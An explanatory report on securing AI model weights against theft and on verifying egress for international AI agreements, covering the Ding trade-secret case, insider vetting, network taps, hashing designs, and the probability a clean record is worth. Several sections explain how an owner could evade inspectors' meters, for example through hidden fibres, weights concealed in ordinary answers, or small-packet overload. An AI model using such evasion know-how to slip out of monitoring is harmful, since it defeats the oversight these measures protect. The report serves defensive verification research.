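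Ding made the first upload on 21 May 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. Google's security staff first noticed an upload, of 66 files, in early December 2023, more than 18 months later. An investigator questioned Ding by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads. Later that month, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. Google's staff went through his laptop's activity logs only after this tip, and found the earlier uploads.

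Google restricted access to sensitive files, checked every device that joined its network, and logged file transfers, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. But Google's security staff testified that one system recorded about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and another recorded 6 million uploads and downloads. Ding's way of copying also removed the details, such as a document's author and original folder, that the monitoring software used to recognise confidential files.

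The door records falsely showed Ding at a US office on 4, 6 and 8 December. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, Google later discovered from its surveillance footage that another employee had scanned his badge while he was in China. The investigator's video call with Ding also took place on the 8th. His laptop's network address would have placed him in China, but nobody compared it with the badge record.

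The Wire China identifies the person with the badge as Ding's intern. She testified that Ding hadn't told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that employees quite often scanned badges for one another. Two-person approval can fail in the same way if the second person thinks they are doing a colleague a small favour.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his actions would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*,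 2026).

Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions apply to five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that Ding had forwarded the documents to anyone.

In August 2025, xAI, now SpaceXAI, filed a civil suit against a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage before he left. These were allegations that a court would still have to test.

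The closest precedent for a theft as large as a set of model weights is the CIA's loss of its hacking tools, which RAND includes among severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the tools from an isolated internal network. The agency's review the following year estimated the loss at between 180 GB and 34 TB, and found that the network had no effective controls on removable media. The CIA learned of the theft about a year after it happened, when WikiLeaks began to publish the files.

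There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone stealing a closed frontier model's weights from its developer, whether on a drive or over a network. The two leaks that RAND counted began with copies the developers had given to others. Meta was sharing its model with approved researchers when the weights appeared online in 2023. Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee for leaking a compressed version of an older model.

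The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. Google discovered the full extent of its losses because of a public investor presentation, and the CIA because of a WikiLeaks release. A state that stole weights and ran them in secret would not give its victim a public clue like these.

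### Vetting and watching the staff

RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion, getting a candidate hired at the company, evading door controls and an armed break-in. The experts RAND consulted varied widely in how feasible they thought the physical and human methods were, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved significant effort. Only two of the 32 interviewees specialized in insider threats, so the concern was not limited to specialists.

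The SL5 draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level, the custodians, may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Every employee fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

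From the third level up, staff have to report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs, and from the fourth they also have to give notice of travel. These rules would have covered much of what Ding concealed. According to the indictment, he spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and met investors there on behalf of another company. But the indictment also alleges that he was already breaking his employment agreement and Google's code of conduct. A duty to disclose helps only if the company checks what staff report, for example by comparing their travel notices with the network addresses their laptops connect from.

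Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting has limits, because a company lacks a government's powers and records. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough without government help. They also ask how closely employers may monitor staff in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California.

### When management gives the order

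All these controls work only if the company wants to stop the person with the drive. If management has ordered the copy, two loyal employees can approve it, a custodian can escort the courier, and the guard can open the door. Nobody has to falsify a record, because the drive can leave as an ordinary backup. Better vetting may even make an inspector's job harder, since it selects people who are loyal to the company and keep its secrets.

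The SL5 draft gives an inspector little help here because it allows the company's own chief security officer or site manager to certify the building. In its appendix, the draft raises the question of whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. RAND also warns that its analysis understates the difficulty for companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. A state that wants to break an agreement it has signed may be able to order someone to make the copy and order everyone who handled it to keep quiet.

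Physical controls are still useful when the network record is clean. Suppose a log shows that 40 GB has left a facility since training began, too little even for the 62.5 GB copy. If door records, camera footage and a drive inventory cover the same period, they narrow down who could have carried a copy out and when. An owner investigating a suspected theft can then question a few people instead of the whole staff.

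The physical evidence is weaker than the log in that a search can miss a drive, while a correct byte count sets a maximum on what left over the network, however skilled the thief. If guards find nine out of ten hidden memory cards, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a single card can hold the whole model. The SL5 draft sets no target for how often exit controls must work. A company could measure how often they do by sending employees through with test cards, as airports test screeners with dummy weapons.

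An owner could use those tests to learn how well its guards stop thieves. But the tests wouldn't reveal whether the owner had ordered guards to let a drive through, so an inspector who suspects the owner needs its own people at the gate. Those people still couldn't rule out that a drive had left before they arrived.

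## Can an outside inspector rely on the owner's meters and logs?

An inspector who distrusts the owner can't rely on records that only the owner controls. The owner can report false readings, fail to declare a cable or send out a copy of the weights before the inspector arrives. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which a government colludes with all its country's companies. The electricity supplier, the data centre's builder and the company that laid the fibre could then all lie to the inspector.

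To conclude from a byte count that no full copy left, the inspector has to establish five things:

1. The inspector knows every site that holds the weights.
2. Every link out of each site has a meter.
3. Nobody took a copy away before metering began.
4. The readings are true and reach the inspector unaltered.
5. Every transfer of weights in the record matches one that the owner had permission to make, and the data went nowhere else.

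The conclusion fails if any of these five is false. If an inspector is 90% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the inspector can be only 59% sure that all five are true. Tamper-evident logs help with only part of the fourth, because they can show that a reading was changed after it was logged but not that it was false from the start.

### Sites, links and earlier copies

A meter can't reveal a site that the inspector doesn't know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists 12 ways to check compliance, some of which could help find undeclared data centres. Inspectors could visit sites or look for electricity use that the owner's reports don't explain. National intelligence services could also search without the suspect's permission.

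Electricity use is a better clue to a running model than to a stored one, because a rack of modern AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts and an unplugged drive uses no power. The inspector might therefore find an undeclared copy only once someone runs it.

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (last updated April 2026) requires that no traffic on a network link can bypass the inspector's equipment. Cankaya considers the edge of the building the best place for this equipment, because all outside traffic passes through a few fibres there, provided the facility has no other connections. Separate cables for different kinds of traffic also help, since a cable's location is harder to fake than the address on a packet.

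Copies made before monitoring began are the hardest problem, because a meter installed today can't count last year's traffic. An owner who expects an agreement may have months to make a copy during negotiations. The owner's old logs are weak evidence that this didn't happen, even if an outsider has held a hash of each entry since the day it was written.

One of Cankaya's example rules for an agreement would require developers to give an independent body a hash of every saved version of a model during and after training. These hashes would show which versions existed by which date. If an exact copy turned up later, the inspector could use its hash to tell which version it was. This wouldn't work for a compressed copy, which would have a different hash. The hashes also can't show how many copies the owner made.

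The inspector might be able to check for leftover copies of the weights inside a declared cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that equipment on the network could upload data to the cluster and confirm that this data fills most of its memory. If random data filled the memory, an undeclared model could not be stored there at the same time. The test would not detect a copy on a drive in another building.

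The best solution is to install the inspector's equipment before a new model starts training, so that nobody can have taken an earlier copy. The developer also must not build the new model from an older one that may have left, since anyone who has the older model would then need only the differences between the two. For models that already exist, the inspector can certify only that no copy left after a stated date, and should assume that the owner may have made one earlier.

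### A prototype that relies on the owner's word

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built their July 2026 prototype under the supervision of MIRI's Aaron Scher. They designed it to detect and prevent large training runs by limiting traffic between machines, so it didn't measure egress, but an egress inspector would face many of the same measurement problems.

The test cluster had two servers, each with two GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. A program on each server read the network counters, and a database collected the readings every 15 seconds. Training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers, while answering text requests averaged about 10 KB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a cap of 1 MB per second and an alert if more than 2 GB passed in an hour. They also tried a training method in which the servers communicate much less often. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about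 100 GB, but the occasional bursts were still easy to distinguish from normal use.

On a fast network, someone could send a short burst of data between two readings fifteen seconds apart without triggering the speed alert, but the bytes would still count towards the hourly total. An egress inspector mainly needs totals, so infrequent readings do little harm if the counter never resets.

Loading a model onto the GPUs was a bigger problem, because it exceeded the 1 MB per second cap. Llama 2 70B, one of the test models, takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter and would take 39 hours to load at that speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or first sending the weights to a server that the inspector trusts and can use to check them. Rare bursts may be acceptable in a system meant to block training, which needs constant communication. Under an egress limit, a dishonest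 owner could use those bursts to send weights out, so only the trusted server would be suitable.

The prototype also relies on the owner to confirm that the program covers every link and that nobody has altered the readings. In the weakest version, the inspector takes the owner's word. In a stronger one, security hardware signs the readings, but a signature can't reveal a link that the program doesn't monitor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured only the main network card and the connections inside each server, so the program missed the management networks.

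They call this version "trivially spoofable" because the owner's own machines take and report all the measurements. They think an average developer could fake the results without much effort. They also estimate that one engineer could install simple monitors and limits in roughly two weeks, but the prototype doesn't test whether an inspector could trust measurements from an owner who wants to cheat.

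### Meters the owner doesn't control

The inspector could install its own meter, but the owner might fear that a rival state had built it to steal the weights. Cankaya's working paper assumes that the inspector would try to steal them. A jointly built meter doesn't easily solve this, because both sides would have to trust the same chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, whose lead author is Cankaya, cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues (2026), which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

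The owner and the inspector can share an optical signal more easily than they can share chips. An optical splitter like those in Greenblatt's design can feed the signal to two meters, one built by each side, and neither meter can change what the other receives. Both sides can test the splitter with ordinary optical instruments. If the two meters' totals agree, neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

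A second splitter, on the line that carries the inspector's readings out of the building, gives the owner a copy of everything the inspector's meter sends. A simple counter that sends one 8-byte reading a minute produces about 11.5 kilobytes a day. Even if every reading were secretly a piece of the model, sending out a 62.5 GB copy would take almost 15,000 years. But a 32-byte encryption key would fit into four readings, so the meter has to be placed where it never receives one.

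Someone still has to make sure that the meters stay connected to the right cables. Cankaya's working paper separates the physical checks as follows:

| Level of checking | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | People who enter or leave and the devices they touch, the cabling of the inspector's equipment, the outer perimeter, suspicious radio signals or sound |
| Random inspection | Splitters and other analogue parts, the radio and sound sensors, who made each device, tamper-evident seals |
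| No trust even after inspection | Chips that one's own side didn't make, and software that it neither wrote nor can prove correct |

Seals make it harder to open a meter unnoticed, but Cankaya doesn't expect seals or similar devices alone to stop a highly capable state. He therefore also wants cameras, sensors or guards at the site for as long as the equipment is in use.

Unannounced visits can help find unlisted links. Surveyors can trace every cable through the walls, compare what they find with the building plans and check supposedly unused fibres for light. The surveyors are unlikely to catch a transfer in progress, because sending 1 TB takes only 80 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, but a hidden fibre usually has to be in place for longer than that. If it stays in place all year and each survey has an even chance of finding it, 12 surveys during the year will almost certainly find it. If the owner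 installs it for just one week, the chance that at least one of 12 randomly timed visits falls in that week is 21%.

If the owner knows when inspectors will visit, it can remove the fibre beforehand. Continuous monitoring reduces this weakness because it could detect someone bringing the fibre in, connecting it or removing it.

Scher and Thiergart propose that both parties monitor the gates and the perimeter. They rate this as feasible in less than two years, since existing fences and cameras are probably good enough if both sides can monitor them. They cite as a precedent START, a nuclear arms treaty with a protocol on inspections and continuous monitoring. They expect inspectors to install their own cameras inside the data centre. However, these measures are mainly meant to stop people from moving AI chips, which are much easier to find than a memory card with a copy of the weights.

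Cankaya points out that the owner could also build a replica of the inspector's system, test attacks on it in secret, and then use only the most reliable one. The attack would have to get past every layer of defence at once. If it disabled a meter, it would also have to supply believable readings, because the inspector would notice if the readings stopped.

Much of Cankaya's case relies on deterrence. An owner who wants to appear compliant won't cheat if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the expected gain. Random checks work well against a forbidden activity that goes on for months, because the inspector has to catch it only once. Taking the weights might involve a single transfer of a few minutes, so random checks have far fewer chances to catch it.

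### Recording content without revealing it

Byte counts are enough for a quiet site but not for a busy one. In his study of network taps, Cankaya estimates that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs sends out about 600 Gbit/s when serving customers. At that rate, 1 TB leaves every 13 seconds. Most of this traffic is formatting, because chat services often wrap each token in a message of about 250 bytes. If the owner added the formatting outside the metered boundary, so that only two bytes per token crossed it, 1 TB would still leave in less than half an hour.

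Several proposals therefore record what the traffic contains as well as how much there is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sketches a system of tamper-evident taps that save random samples of everything entering or leaving the AI chips. In the same year, 2025, Harack and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters", which commit the owner to a record of a cluster's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* turns these ideas into a design for a building's outside links:

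1. A device on each link calculates hashes of the traffic and sends the inspector only the hashes.
2. The owner stores the content itself.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to enter the matching content into a secure computing facility.
4. The facility checks whether the owner's declared work explains the content, for example by re-running the model, and reports only the result.

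The check would catch an owner who sent weights openly through such a link, because the log entry would either contain data that no declared work explains or fail to match the hashes. Weights hidden in ordinary-looking answers are harder to catch. The researchers estimate that at a fully used site with 200,000 GPUs, an owner could still hide about 40 Mbit/s in answers that pass the re-run, enough to carry 1 TB in less than three days.

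The random checks can be few if the owner misreports a fixed share of its traffic. With k checks and a misreported share p, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports 0.1% of its records. This holds however much traffic there is, but a stolen copy has a fixed size and makes up a smaller share of a busier site's traffic. At 1 TB a day, a 62.5 GB copy is 0.2% of a month's traffic, and 3,200 checks would almost certainly find part of it. At 600 Gbit/s, it is about one part in 3 million, and the same number of checks would have a 0.1% chance. For a 95% chance, the inspector would need over 9 million checks a month. That may be feasible, as Cankaya's working paper expects automated systems to screen millions of pieces of work a day.

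### Customers' privacy and the owner's secrets

An owner has good reasons to keep its records from an inspector, even if it has never moved any weights. A flow log can reveal who the customers are and when they use the service. Detailed traffic volumes could show how fast the business is growing, and the content of the traffic includes private conversations.

Sharing only totals avoids most of this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think traffic volumes can be shared without harming customers' privacy, though they say the figures might reveal something about the models. A site that sends out little data could give the inspector one total a month, which is enough for the byte-count argument. Gaps in the record would be harder for the inspector to notice, however.

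When the inspector needs to check content, the hashes keep it secret only if nobody can guess it. A long conversation is practically impossible to guess, but if a log entry contains only a customer's IPv4 address, a computer can quickly find it by hashing all 4.3 billion or so possible addresses. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and revealing the number only if the inspector challenges that entry.

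The inspector's device may see the content before it calculates the hashes. The design therefore lets the owner copy everything the device sends and recalculate the hashes to check that the device sends nothing else. The owner also controls the timing of those messages, so the device can't signal through the gaps between them.

Cankaya requires that confidential data never leave the monitored facility, even encrypted. The secure computing facility would therefore have to be on site, and it would report only what both sides had agreed to disclose. He would also let the owner insist on inspection teams whose members have varied backgrounds and watch each other.

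These measures answer much of the objection about the inspector, but they create another risk to customers. The owner has to store the content for as long as the agreement requires, including conversations that customers may want deleted. Cankaya expects the law on this to vary from case to case. If the owner deletes a conversation, it can't answer a challenge about that conversation, and a dishonest owner could use customers' deletion requests as an excuse for missing records.

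### How close the equipment is to use

The parts of a network tap are well established. Cankaya's study cites the German stock exchange, which uses dozens of devices to record and time-stamp all traffic from traders' machines at its site. Other companies sell similar products for recording trades, and a German firm makes a network card approved for classified NATO traffic. Unlike the traders, though, an AI company under suspicion owns the building where its traffic would be recorded, so the exchange's experience mainly shows that the electronics work.

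Cankaya, one of the main advocates of the idea, estimates that the main components for a site with 200,000 GPUs would cost $885,000, even with 100 times the traffic he expects. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost, according to an Epoch AI estimate he cites. His estimate excludes guards, inspectors and the secure computing facility, which could easily cost more than the taps.

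According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Ulyssean built a prototype of a physical network tap in 2025, and the engineering firm Amodo Design built one in 2026. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of how fast ordinary equipment can hash traffic on a 400 Gbit/s link. A 32-core server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes using two of the three types of hash tested, but it couldn't keep up with packets of 512 bytes or less using any of them. A special network processor reached only about 162 Gbit/s.

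Amodo Design doubts that a server on every link would be acceptable in a system with more than 10,000 links. A building's few outside fibres are much easier to monitor, but small packets are still a problem there. A chat message with one token and its formatting is well below 512 bytes, and a dishonest owner could send small packets to overload the inspector's server. If the server only receives a copy of the light from a splitter, the packets it misses still leave the building. A device that sits in the path and forwards only packets it has already hashed would be safer.

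The two faster types of hash also need a secret key, which makes them awkward for two parties who distrust each other. An owner without the key can't recalculate the hashes to check that the inspector's device is sending nothing else, but an owner with the key may be able to find different content that gives the same hash. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only when packets were very large (9,000 bytes). Cankaya estimates that an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, could run another keyless hash at 400 Gbit/s with capacity to spare. Amodo Design plans to build an FPGA prototype next.

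The full gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is still a design. The researchers simulated part of it in software at about 39 Mbit/s, less than a thousandth of the speed of one 100 Gbit/s link. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a simpler device that limits the average traffic on the outside link of each group of servers. Those limits are meant to control what kind of work the servers can do, so an inspector would have to choose different ones to protect weights.

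A simple byte counter with a splitter for each side could probably be ready first, because it needs neither hashes nor a secure computing facility. It would suit a site that only trains models, or an enclave with a low egress limit. A site that serves the public would need equipment that can distinguish weights from answers, which still has to be built and then attacked by independent testers.

### What a clean record is worth

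How much a clean record proves depends on how likely the record would be to look clean even if a copy had left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the owner has sent a copy away. The meters detect 95% of the transfers that pass through them, and they raise a false alarm in 2% of cases when no copy passes through.

Let a be the share of illicit transfers that would avoid the meters. If a copy left, the chance of a clean record is

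0.98a + 0.05(1 − a)

because a copy that avoids the meters produces a clean record unless there happens to be a false alarm. If no copy left, the chance is 0.98. After a clean record, the suspicion is therefore

0.2 × (0.98a + 0.05(1 − a)) / [0.2 × (0.98a + 0.05(1 − a)) + 0.8 × 0.98]

| Share of transfers that would avoid the meters | Suspicion after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 2.4% |
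| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 20% |

If half of all transfers would avoid the meters, perfect meters would lower the suspicion only from 12% to 11%. Finding enough of the unmetered routes that only a quarter of transfers would avoid the meters would lower it to 7%. The inspector should therefore spend the next month's budget searching for cables.

False alarms matter most when suspicion is low. If the inspector starts with a 1% suspicion and only 5% of transfers would avoid the meters, an alarm raises suspicion to about 31%, so most alarms would still be false. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating, while a cheater could try to pass off real violations as faults. He wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate an alarm until they can attribute it to error or malice.

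The table treats *a* as a fixed property of the building, which is reasonable for a thief who doesn't know where the meters are or can reach only some of the exits. But an owner knows where the meters are and can use any exit. If even one unmetered route can carry the weights, the owner will choose it every time, and *a* approaches one. A clean record is then just as likely whether or not a copy left, so the suspicion stays at 20%. Twelve clean months in a row wouldn't lower it, because the owner could avoid the meters in all twelve.

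To lower the suspicion, the inspector has to make the other routes risky as well. Suppose searches, in the form of surveys, gate checks and cameras, would catch 60% of the transfers that avoid the meters, with no false alarms. The owner would still prefer those routes, since the meters would catch 95% of transfers over the network. If both the meters and the searches find nothing, the suspicion falls to about 9%. Better meters wouldn't reduce it further, but searches that catch 80% would bring it down to about 5%. The meters are still necessary, because without them the owner could send the copy over the network at no risk.

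Inspectors would not catch a copy made before they arrived, and an owner who expected the agreement would make the copy then. For a model that already exists, the inspectors could therefore do everything right and still have the same 20% suspicion. If they arrive before a new model's training begins, the owner has no chance to copy it before they arrive.
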